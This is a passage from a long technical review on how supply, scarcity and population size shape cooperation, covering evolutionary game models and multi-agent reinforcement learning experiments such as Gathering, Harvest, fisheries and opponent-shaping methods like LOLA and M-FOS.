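The effect disappears if the population can grow with its supply. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) simulated an earlier model agent by agent. In that model, the environment provides a fixed total supply that all agents share. Agents can store any amount, split when they exceed 1,000 units, and die at random at a constant rate. Doubling the total supply doubles the number of agents, as in the process Malthus described, so each ends up with as much as before and the mix of cooperators and defectors does not change.

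The mix of cooperators and defectors does depend on how much theft uses up and brings in. In one pair of simulations, each attack used up 660 of the defector's units. The two types coexisted when a fully successful attack gained the defector a net 310 units, but cooperators took over when it gained only 10. Cooperators often had less in store than defectors could take, so the average theft brought in less than the maximum.

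*Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) reduced this model to equations in which agents again store one unit or none. The mix of cooperators and defectors now depends on the attack cost q and on the number of attacks an armed defector can make in an average lifetime. At q = 0.7, cooperators die out if that number is 1 and survive alongside defectors if it is 10. Total supply again determines only population size.

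In the first version, agents need the resource to reproduce but not to stay alive. In the second, staying alive also uses it up, and an agent with none left dies if it has to spend a unit or is attacked. Cooperators can now take over completely, and they do so when q is above about 0.72. Defectors take over when q is below about 0.62, and the types coexist only in the narrow range between. The supply of the resource still has no effect on which type wins.

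So the 2013 result requires both a limit on supply and a second limit, such as space, that prevents the population from adjusting to that supply. If only supply is limited, a poor environment holds fewer agents, but each is no poorer than an agent in a rich environment.

These models assume that any agent can meet any other. *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks under limited resources* (Veradi Isfahani and Fazileh, 2014) puts Requejo and Camacho's agent-by-agent model on a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many links and most have few. Each new agent is linked to its parent, so relatives tend to be neighbours. With the same supply and potential gain from theft, cooperators took over at lower attack costs than in a well-mixed population, and the two types coexisted over a narrower range. Clusters of related cooperators around the best-connected agents are a likely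 reason, but Veradi Isfahani and Fazileh did not check for them.

### Small groups that grow

In the models so far, cooperators do not help the population grow. *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations* (Melbinger, Cremer and Frey, 2010) studies what happens when they do, as when bacteria release molecules that help every nearby cell take up iron. In the model, a share x of cooperators multiplies a group's birth rates by 1 + px, but defectors still reproduce slightly faster than cooperators within the group. The death rate rises with group size N as N/K, so a group of defectors levels off at K members.

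Melbinger and colleagues simulated 10,000 groups for each setting. The groups started with only a few members each, and on average half were cooperators. The cooperators' share across all groups rose at first, although defectors had the advantage in every group. For example, one group of four might start with three cooperators and grow to 80 members, 56 of them cooperators, while another group of four starts with one cooperator and grows to 30 members, 6 of them cooperators. The cooperators' share falls from 75 to 70 per cent in the first group and from 25 to 20 per cent in the second, but across both groups it rises from 50 to 56 per cent, or 62 of the 110 agents.

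The effect needs small founding groups, because chance makes their compositions differ widely. It also needs weak selection, so that groups grow before defectors take over. The approximate condition is

sN₀ < p/(1 + px₀),

where s is the strength of selection, N₀ the number of founders and x₀ the cooperators' average starting share. With the values in the simulations, s = 0.05, p = 10 and x₀ = 0.5, groups must start with fewer than about 33 members.

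The rise is temporary. With K = 100, a group that is half cooperators can grow towards 600 members, but it shrinks back to 100 as defectors displace the cooperators. Melbinger and colleagues suggest that cooperation might last if groups repeatedly broke up and small groups founded new populations, as some bacteria do. Growth helps cooperators here because more cooperative groups grow larger, so a host that gave every group the same fixed number of places would remove this advantage.

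### Thin populations

Population size can also matter by changing how many agents take part in each interaction. In the four-agent public goods game with a tripled pot, each unit contributed returns 3/4 of a unit to the contributor. If only two agents take part, it returns 3/2, so each agent gains by contributing, whatever the other does.

Hauert (2006), in *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, describes a model, developed with Miranda Holmes and Michael Doebeli, in which population size depends on the agents' payoffs. Agents die at a constant rate d. Each reproduces at the rate z(b + f), where z is the fraction of space that is empty, b is a basic birth rate and f is the agent's average payoff from public goods games. When defectors spread, payoffs fall and the population shrinks. Groups then become smaller, which can make contributing worthwhile again. Cooperators recover, and the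 population grows until groups are large enough for defectors to regain the advantage.

If the death rate instead adjusts to keep density constant, the model becomes the ordinary replicator equation, and the cooperators disappear. Their survival therefore depends on letting the population shrink, but the population can also shrink to extinction. With groups of up to eight and d = 0.5, the corrigendum to *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) shows the whole population dying out when the pot is multiplied by 2.3. With a multiplier of 5, cooperators and defectors coexist unless the population starts too sparse or with too many defectors. Their numbers keep oscillating only in a very small range of multipliers, around 2.76 in this example.

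High mortality may have a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that high mortality can help cooperators invade by keeping the population sparse. This works only if cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance.

### Payoffs that change with the resource

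Agents can also deplete a resource and so change the game they are playing. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, let E stand for the state of a shared resource, from 0 when it is depleted to 1 when it is full. At E = 1 the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. At E = 0 they are reversed, so that cooperators earn 5 or 1 where defectors earn 3 or 0. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average. The cooperators' advantage in growth is then

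(1 + x)(1 − 2E),

which is positive when the resource is less than half full. Cooperators restore the resource and defectors run it down. If a cooperator restores it twice as fast as a defector degrades it, the resource recovers whenever more than a third of the agents cooperate.

With these payoffs, the population cycles. Cooperators spread while the resource is depleted and restore it, but defectors then invade and deplete it again. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

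With other payoffs, the swings may grow or die out. Using the subscript 1 for the full state and 0 for the depleted state, and still assuming that defection pays in the full state and cooperation in the depleted one, they grow if

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

Each side of the condition divides what the better action gains against a defector by what it gains against a cooperator. In one example the ratios are 0.5 and 0.17, and the resource stays close to full depletion for longer each time before it recovers. In another they are 0.33 and 0.63, and the population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors with the resource partly used. A large S₀ − P₀, the gain from cooperating rather than defecting against a defector when the resource is depleted, therefore helps to prevent the tragedy. If defection is the better action in the depleted state too, the population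 ends up with no cooperators and no resource.

Scarcity helps cooperators in this model because Weitz and colleagues chose payoffs that make cooperation worthwhile when the resource runs low. Those payoffs may fit bacteria that produce a missing nutrient, but herdsmen on a bare pasture may have good reason to take the last of the grass. The Requejo and Camacho model is stronger evidence that scarcity helps cooperators, because their advantage there follows from the rules about theft and storage.

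The speed at which the resource responds does not affect the outcome in Weitz and colleagues' model, but it does in the more general framework of Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay's *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (2020). *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports that when each place has its own resource, fast enough resource updating turns the oscillations into a steady state.

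### Which assumptions decide the result

In a well-mixed population with exponential growth, a limit can reverse the direction of selection only by changing the sign of r_C − r_D. A cap enforced by random deletion lowers both rates equally, so the sign stays the same. Scarcity can change the sign only if it harms defectors more than cooperators. That happens if defectors need stored goods to attack and waste them on victims that have none, if lower population density makes groups smaller, or if depletion makes it profitable for an agent to restore the resource. In populations divided into separate groups, cooperators can also gain share overall while losing share within every group, provided that cooperative groups are free to outgrow the others.

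Extra supply leaves the mix of types unchanged if the population grows to match it, but can eliminate cooperators if the number of places is fixed. Software agents may not reproduce, die and compete as these models assume. If they do, then on a server with a fixed number of places and a small energy budget, the limit on places ensures that a type that always grows more slowly disappears, while the energy budget can determine which type grows more slowly.

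## What independent learners do when supply changes

Agents can also change their behaviour by learning, without births or deaths. An independent learner learns only from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Many experiments on supply use such learners, often with a rule called Q-learning.

### How a Q-learner updates

A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. The estimate is the total reward it expects if it takes that action and then acts as well as it knows how, with each later step's reward counting δ times as much as the one before. Suppose it takes action a, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′. It then changes its estimate:

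Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is the highest estimate for any action a′ in the new situation, and η is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's estimate for stepping left is 2, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The agent steps left and collects an apple worth 1, and its best estimate in the new situation is 3. The step was therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 3.7, to 2.17. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to keep testing the others.

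In a simple world, the estimates fit in a table. Each agent in Zhang and Zhao (2026), *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, distinguishes 729 situations and has three possible moves in each, so it stores 2,187 estimates. If an agent sees the world as an image, the table would be far too large, so a neural network called a deep Q-network calculates the estimates instead.

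In the one-round cap game, nothing follows the payoff, so the δ term disappears and each estimate moves towards the average payoff of its action. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the estimates approach 2p for cooperating and 1 + 2p for defecting, like the growth rates under selection. Both agents therefore shift towards defection. This lowers p and both estimates, but the gap between the estimates stays at 1. If each agent still picks at random a tenth of the time, p ends at 0.05 and the estimates at 0.1 and 1.1. The learners reach the Nash equilibrium without knowing the payoffs in advance or that they have a partner.

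Independent learners don't always stay in mutual defection, because their estimates for rarely tried actions go out of date. Two defectors may both still have an estimate for cooperation from when it earned more. If their estimates for defection fall below it at the same time, they both switch to cooperation and earn 2 each until random defections lead one of them back to defecting.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained 15 deep Q-learners on the cap game's payoffs, randomly assigning them to new groups of five every round. The agents consistently defected. When Wu and Silva added a bonus for a good reputation to each agent's reward, the agents cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds.

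### Dilemmas played out over many moves

Sparing a pasture takes a long series of actions, whereas handing over a cap takes only one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions from what it observes.

To test whether a game is a dilemma, researchers sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, let them play whole games against each other, and use the average total rewards as the payoffs R, S, T and P. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if agents have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. A Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Since fear alone is enough, the definition also covers the Stag Hunt. Sorting the policies requires a judgement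 about how much aggression counts as defection.

### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues' founding experiment used a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. A new apple appears in the same place after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Hitting the rival earns no reward directly, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

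Leibo and colleagues varied the regrowth time and the removal time, trained deep Q-learners for 40 million steps in each setting, and counted how often the agents fired. Agents became highly aggressive where apples regrew slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and fired less where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further learning changed the rate of firing, the rate almost always rose.

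A simplified calculation shows why both settings matter. Suppose each of two agents can collect at most one apple every two steps, they share the supply equally, and an attack takes 10 steps in which the attacker collects nothing.

| Apples supplied per step | Removal time in steps | Extra apples while the rival is away | Apples lost by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
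| 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

Agents benefit from attacking only in the top row. In the bottom row, no number of apples would satisfy an agent's goal, but apples are still abundant because the agents' speed limits how many they can collect, so conflict would return if the agents were faster.

Cooperation in the repeated cap game needs a high δ, but Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents, those with a higher δ, attacked more. An attack takes time now and brings apples later, so agents that value future rewards have more reason to attack. The threat that makes patience useful in the cap game was also missing, since the agents' networks received only the current view and kept no record of earlier attacks. Where apples regrew faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

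When Leibo and colleagues played the trained policies against each other, most of the dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never has the apples to itself.

### Why the same change can help in one game and hurt in another

In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and each gets more if both are there. Leibo and colleagues varied this distance and the bonus for hunting together. Increasing either led to more captures with both wolves present. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner.

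Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the game. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that a larger network can learn the harder behaviour, which is attacking in one game and cooperating in the other. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes skill, while collecting apples hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

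Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a payoff table would not show this difference. The result also means that limiting computation has no fixed effect on cooperation, even among agents with the same learning rule.

### Apples that may never grow back

Agents in Gathering cannot damage the supply, because every apple regrows after a fixed delay. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on the remaining stock. An apple's chance of regrowing in a given step depends on how many other apples are within two squares.

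| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

An apple in a full patch grows back after 10 steps on average, and one with a single neighbour after 100. If an agent takes the last apple in a patch, nothing grows there until the game resets at about 1,000 steps. A single deep Q-learner on a small map learned to harvest without destroying its supply. Twelve learners on a larger map went through three phases.

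Perolat and colleagues call the first 900 or so games "naivety". The agents collected the apples they came across as they wandered and left plenty behind. The beam, which removes an agent for 25 steps, brought them no benefit, and they largely stopped using it. In the "tragedy" phase that followed, they had become so good at finding apples that none were left about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.

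From about game 1,500, in the phase called "maturity", the agents learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce and take their share. They later attacked when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level, because agents cannot harvest while out of the game. Keeping four of the twelve agents out at any moment takes about 160 beam hits in 1,000 steps. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents' final policies were much less sustainable.

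Perolat and colleagues measure peace by the average number of agents in play, and sustainability by the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives an average time of about 500, and a steady harvest that ends halfway through gives about 250. During naivety, peace rose while sustainability fell, and the reverse happened during maturity.

The attackers gave up nothing for the others, so the recovery was not cooperation. They also attacked more than was good for the group. Late in training, whatever the others did, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam, but the total harvest was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not use it. When only one agent had a beam, it drove the others from a small territory and kept a healthy stock of apples there, while they stripped most of the rest of the map. It had a reason to leave some apples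 unpicked because it would collect the new growth itself.

### Which of these findings have held up

The tragedy recurs in later experiments. Wu and Silva trained ten deep Q-learners on a version of this game, now usually called Harvest. The average return peaked near 67 apples and then fell to about 50, while the average collection time dropped from about 480 to 260. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for its comparison agents, which left hardly any apples by the end of a game. In *SocialJax* (2025), agents with individual rewards typically take the last apple in a patch, while those trained on a common reward leave more, so apples regrow faster.

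The recovery is less reliable. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced Perolat and colleagues' results with deep Q-learning. But agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts action probabilities directly and learns only from recent experience, stayed in the tragedy phase under every setting tried, even with prolonged training. Caftory and colleagues suspect that once every game ends in depletion, PPO agents have no recent examples of better outcomes to learn from, but they did not test this. The learning rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Wu and Silva's deep Q-learners had a beam and did not recover either.

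These studies do not repeat Leibo and colleagues' comparison of scarce and plentiful apples. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses Gathering to test policies written by language models, fixes the apples' regrowth time at 25 steps. The finding that scarcity makes learners attack therefore still rests mainly on the original experiment. The point at which aggression stops being worthwhile also depends on how fast agents can collect and aim.

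### More fish, or more fishers

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) varied supply directly in a model fishery with 2 to 64 learners. Each agent chooses a fishing effort from 0 to 1, knowing only its own last effort and catch. The fish multiply between rounds, and a given effort catches more when fish are plentiful. At the growth rate used in the experiments, N agents fishing at full effort can never wipe out the fish if the natural stock (the level without any fishing) is above about 0.79N. If it is below 0.5N, they catch all the fish in a single round.

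Raising the natural stock above the safe threshold removes the risk of collapse, but the dilemma remains until the natural stock reaches about 1.46 times the threshold, when full effort becomes the best constant plan for the group. If the natural stock is 5 per cent above the threshold and everyone fishes at full effort, the equations give a stock that settles at about a fifth of its natural level. The catch is then only 36 per cent of what the best constant effort would yield.

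The number of agents mattered even when the stock per agent was the same. Groups of four settled on about 40 per cent effort when full effort would have emptied the stock at once, so independent learners can learn restraint. Without outside help, groups of 32 and 64 avoided collapse only where even full effort was safe. A likely reason is that an agent in a large group bears little of the damage it does and has little influence on whether the fish survive.

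Danassis and colleagues then showed all agents the same repeating sequence of numbers, unrelated to the fish. The agents used it to time their fishing. In one group of four, two fished on odd numbers and two on even ones. Across the settings compared, the signal raised total catch by 258 per cent on average, but the gain fell below 10 per cent once fish were plentiful. Scarcity was therefore difficult partly because the agents had to coordinate. The learning method also mattered, since the successful agents used PPO and another standard method never found a sustainable policy.

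### When one agent's find is still there for others

In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) compared rival and non-rival goods. Their learners cannot see the targets they search for, but they can see nearby agents and whether those agents have just found something. After an agent finds a target, the target is empty for a while, either for every agent (the rival version) or only for the finder (the non-rival version).

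Agents that could see far enough stopped searching alone. They waited until a successful agent came into view and headed straight for it, which made them gather in groups. With rival targets, this happened only when agents could see farther, because the target beside a successful agent was usually empty, and following was worthwhile only if the target might refill before they arrived. Agents kept searching alone for longer when there were more non-rival targets, since they needed less help. Following others is not cooperation, but the result shows that abundance can make agents rely less on one another.

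Agents can use up something scarce just by gathering in one place. In Zhang and Zhao's model, 448 agents produce a shared resource, 192 only consume it, and all of them lose reward in crowded places. When the producers learned to move towards richer places, they gained about 2 per cent more benefit from the resource than when they moved at random. But the reward lost to crowding more than doubled, and total welfare fell by a fifth. Penalizing agents for the crowding they caused recovered much of the loss.

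### Sharing and trade

Abundant resources can also remove a reason to help. Mazzolini and Celani (2019), in *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing*, solved a two-player game mathematically to find the policies that ideal learners would reach. In each round, one player collects *a* units of food and either splits the food equally or keeps three quarters of it. A player that gets less than half a unit is too weak to collect anything next time.

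When *a* is at least 1 and below 2, an equal split keeps the partner fit but a selfish one does not. Sharing is then the best policy for a selfish player, provided that both players are equally likely to collect next and δ is above 1/2. Outside that range, sharing equally has no advantage. If *a* is 0.8, even an equal share leaves the partner too weak, and if *a* is 3, a quarter is enough to keep the partner healthy. Like Hume's rules of property, this kind of generosity is useful only between extreme scarcity and abundance.

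Agents may also have plenty of one good and none of another. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put four learners in a world with two foods in opposite corners. Eating both at once earns ten times as much as eating one. At night, the agents must gather round a campfire to avoid a penalty, and most have time to collect only one food during the day. After about 55,000 rounds of training, they began to trade by putting down half a unit and picking up what their partner had left. Trade later settled at about nine units of each food over three nights.

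Garbus and Pollack also describe an earlier environment, Fruit Market, in which agents could make binding offers and learned prices that followed supply and demand. When those agents could only drop and pick up fruit, they learned not to give any away. Trade is worthwhile when each agent has what the other lacks, but learners still have to discover it. In Garbus and Pollack's newer environment, trade developed only when something kept the agents together for long enough.

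## Learning rules that take other learners into account

Independent learners adjust to what a partner does now and ignore how their own behaviour will change what the partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a learning rule that accounts for this effect without changing the payoffs. Later researchers use the term "opponent shaping" for any method by which one agent steers another's learning.

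### The ordinary step and the added term

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues describe a policy by five probabilities: that of cooperating in the first round, and that of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Let θ¹ be the numbers that set these probabilities for agent 1, θ² the same for agent 2, and V¹ and V² the total discounted rewards the two agents expect. An independent learner takes the step

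θ¹ ← θ¹ + η₁ ∇₁V¹.

The gradient ∇₁V¹ lists how fast V¹ rises with each of agent 1's parameters, and η₁ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take such a step too, Δθ² = η₂ ∇₂V², and tries to raise its reward after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). For small steps, this gives

θ¹ ← θ¹ + η₁ ∇₁V¹ + η₁η₂ (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

In the added term, ∇₂V¹ lists how much agent 1 gains from a change in each of its partner's parameters. The table ∇₁∇₂V² shows how each of agent 1's parameters affects the partner's incentive to change each of the partner's parameters. Multiplying the two (the ᵀ turns a column into a row) gives the change in agent 1's parameters that would make the partner's next step benefit agent 1.

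A simplified cap game shows why this favours reciprocity. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected, while the partner cooperates with probability y whatever happened before. Agent 1 then cooperates in a share x = q + (p − q)y of rounds. Receiving a cap is worth 2 and handing one over costs 1, so the average payoffs per round are

V¹ = 1 + 2y − x and V² = 1 + 2x − y.

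V² rises with y at the rate 2(p − q) − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate only if p − q is more than 1/2. An independent learner in agent 1's place never makes the difference that large. V¹ falls as p or q rises, so the learner lowers both until it always defects. LOLA adds 2η₂(2 − (p − q)) to the slope for p and subtracts the same amount from the slope for q. If p, q and y all start at 1/2 and η₂ is 0.5, the ordinary slopes for p and q are both −0.5, but LOLA's are +1.5 for p and −2.5 for q. Agent 1 therefore moves towards p = 1 and q = 0, which is Tit for Tat.

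### First results

Foerster and colleagues used the cap game's payoffs minus 3, and several later papers also use payoffs that differ from the cap game's only by a constant. With the 3 added back, pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 per round over 50 training runs, close to mutual defection, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94, close to mutual cooperation. The LOLA agents played Tit for Tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for independent learners. Nobody had programmed them to play it, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers.

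These agents knew their partner's parameters and payoffs exactly. When they had to estimate the slopes from samples of 4,000 games, the average fell to 1.83. Foerster and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer their partner's policy from its moves.

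LOLA is internally inconsistent because each agent treats its partner as an independent learner even when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *LOQA* (2024) lists several repairs, including making the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent and blending LOLA with a more stable rule.

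The inconsistency can hurt both agents in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each prefers that the other swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) set the payoff for a crash at −100 each. Its LOLA agents learned to drive straight so that the other driver would learn to swerve. This worked against independent learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −86.

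### Shaping a whole learning history

A LOLA agent looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, covers the partner's whole learning history by treating learning as a game. In each round, the agent sees both players' current policies and chooses its next one, while the partner makes an ordinary update. The agent's score is its total reward over 100 updates. It learns a rule for choosing policies by trial and error over many such histories. It does not need to know how the partner learns, but in simple games it must see the partner's policy.

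M-FOS averaged 2.49 against an independent learner, more than the score for mutual cooperation. The learner averaged 0.86, less than it would have got by always defecting. M-FOS played Tit for Tat until the learner cooperated often, then alternated between defecting and rewarding cooperation just enough to keep the learner learning to cooperate.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced SHAPER, which uses only its own observations and retains memory between games. It too learned to exploit independent learners.

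### The extortion objection

These results support the main objection to opponent shaping, which is that an agent that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has strategies that do this reliably. In the simplified cap game, suppose agent 1 plays p = 0.6 and q = 0. It then cooperates at 0.6 times its partner's rate y, so V¹ = 1 + 1.4y and V² = 1 + 0.2y. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.2 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Agent 1 gets 2.4, so its gain is seven times its partner's.

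Language models can learn to exploit a partner as well. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two ordinary learners defected against each other and earned 1 each per round, but when one agent was trained to shape its partner's learning, it earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.1.

An exploited partner may still be better off than it would be without shaping. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an independent learner, the LOLA agent earned 1.72 and the learner 1.46, both well above the payoff for mutual defection. However, the partners of M-FOS and of the language-model agent earned less than that payoff.

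Another reply is that the exploited agent can start shaping too. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, an agent earned more by using LOLA than by learning independently, whichever of the two methods its partner used. A more elaborate version, which anticipates a LOLA step by its partner, gained nothing from trying to exploit LOLA, and they took this as an encouraging sign that there would be no arms race. But M-FOS later earned 2.27 against LOLA's 0.91, so a shaper that looks further ahead can exploit one that does not.

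### When both sides shape

Two fixed extorters with p = 0.6 and q = 0 end up defecting, because each responds by cooperating less often than the other did. But if one cooperates one extra time, it loses 1 and prompts on average 0.6 extra acts of cooperation, worth 1.2. Both therefore gain by becoming more generous, and if they are still learning, they can move towards full cooperation.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found this pattern in experiments. Their agents learned to extort independent learners, and two such extorters then learned to cooperate with each other. In a mixed group of shapers and independent learners, the shapers cooperated with one another even if they had started out always defecting, but in a group of only shapers they remained stuck in mutual defection. A shaper needs independent learners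 in the group because they change visibly from game to game, which lets it see that its behaviour affects what others learn.

The same analysis explains when LOLA works. If a LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, the partner it predicts stays close to the real one, which is also a shaper. If it looks 20 steps ahead, it predicts a partner that has become thoroughly exploitable. Both agents then try to extort each other and do badly.

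Meulemans and colleagues' learning rule, COALA-PG, requires only information that an agent can observe. A single policy remembers several successive games and learns from their total reward, including the reward from games played after the partner has updated. Independent learners usually update on a batch of many games, so one action in one game changes the update only slightly, but that change affects every later game in the batch. COALA-PG adds up these small effects, which earlier rules underweighted. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with M-FOS's rule, the whole group defected.

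They also tested CleanUp-lite, in which two agents pick apples that grow only if an agent cleans a river. Each agent can freeze the other for a while. COALA-PG agents froze each other less, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained by earlier methods. When paired with independent learners, COALA-PG agents made them do most of the cleaning, but the independent learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods.

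The finding about mixed groups needs further confirmation. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt COALA-PG, for which no code was available. Their version learned to exploit independent learners but did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups.

### Inferring a partner's strategy during play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without separating shapers from independent learners. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so to do well they had to work out the opponent's strategy from its moves and adapt before the game ended.

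This ability makes an agent open to extortion, because an opponent can influence how it adapts. Weis and colleagues tested this by freezing one adaptive agent and training a second against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When they trained two such extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. In the full mixture, agents learned to cooperate under two learning methods, each repeated ten times.

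When Weis and colleagues revealed the opponent's strategy or type at the start, the agents no longer needed to adapt during the game and ended in mutual defection instead of cooperating. Removing the fixed strategies also led to mutual defection. Under the more standard of the two learning methods, some pairs of former extorters began to cooperate but later returned to defection.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach, with an agent that predicts how its partner will respond to each action and estimates the partner's benefit as what it would gain in the partner's place. This estimate requires both agents to have the same actions and similarly ordered payoffs. One version of the agent always gives weight to the partner's benefit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent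 3, an ordinary learner exploited this version, earning 3.7 while the agent earned 0.7. Another version punishes the partner for a fixed number of rounds when the partner's actions harm it too much. Ordinary learners paired with this version learned to cooperate, and the joint payoff reached 5.99 out of 6, compared with 2 for two ordinary learners.

Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-lite, where the agents mainly had to coordinate. Joint reward averaged 18 with the agent that never punished and 16 with the one that did. Results varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

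### Shapers that did not train together

Agents from different developers will not usually have trained against each other. Lee and colleagues tested this case in a tournament that included their own method, DUOS. DUOS learns an update rule that uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. The table gives average payoffs per round in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. LOLA had to infer its partner's policy from the partner's moves.

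| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and an independent learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Most pairs of different shapers scored far below what mutual cooperation would have earned them. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against independent learners, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this taught them mainly to exploit. When these two played each other in Chicken, they crashed so often that they averaged 0.06 and 0.26, although each would have earned 3 if both had swerved. In the Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by exploiting a cooperator, they each earned 3.97 out of a possible 4.

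DUOS cooperated well with copies of itself, including copies from separate training runs. But this is weak evidence that selfish shapers come to cooperate, because when DUOS trained against its own copies, Lee and colleagues rewarded each agent with the average of the two payoffs. A developer who controls both copies can share rewards this way, but rival developers would first have to agree to it.

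### Computation and larger groups

LOLA's added term contains one slope for every pair of parameters, with one parameter from each learner, so two policies with five parameters each give 25 slopes, and two networks with a thousand each give a million. Programs can avoid storing all of them, but according to Lu and colleagues, estimates of such slopes are usually noisy and make learning unstable.

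Later methods mostly replace these calculations with large numbers of simulated games. M-FOS trained on about 2.8 million learning histories to learn to cooperate with copies of itself in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a version of DUOS trained on 256,000 to do the same. Weis and colleagues' main method used about 800,000 games and also simulated 15 rounds ahead before each move. An agent that needs little information about its partner when deployed may therefore have needed a lot of computation beforehand.

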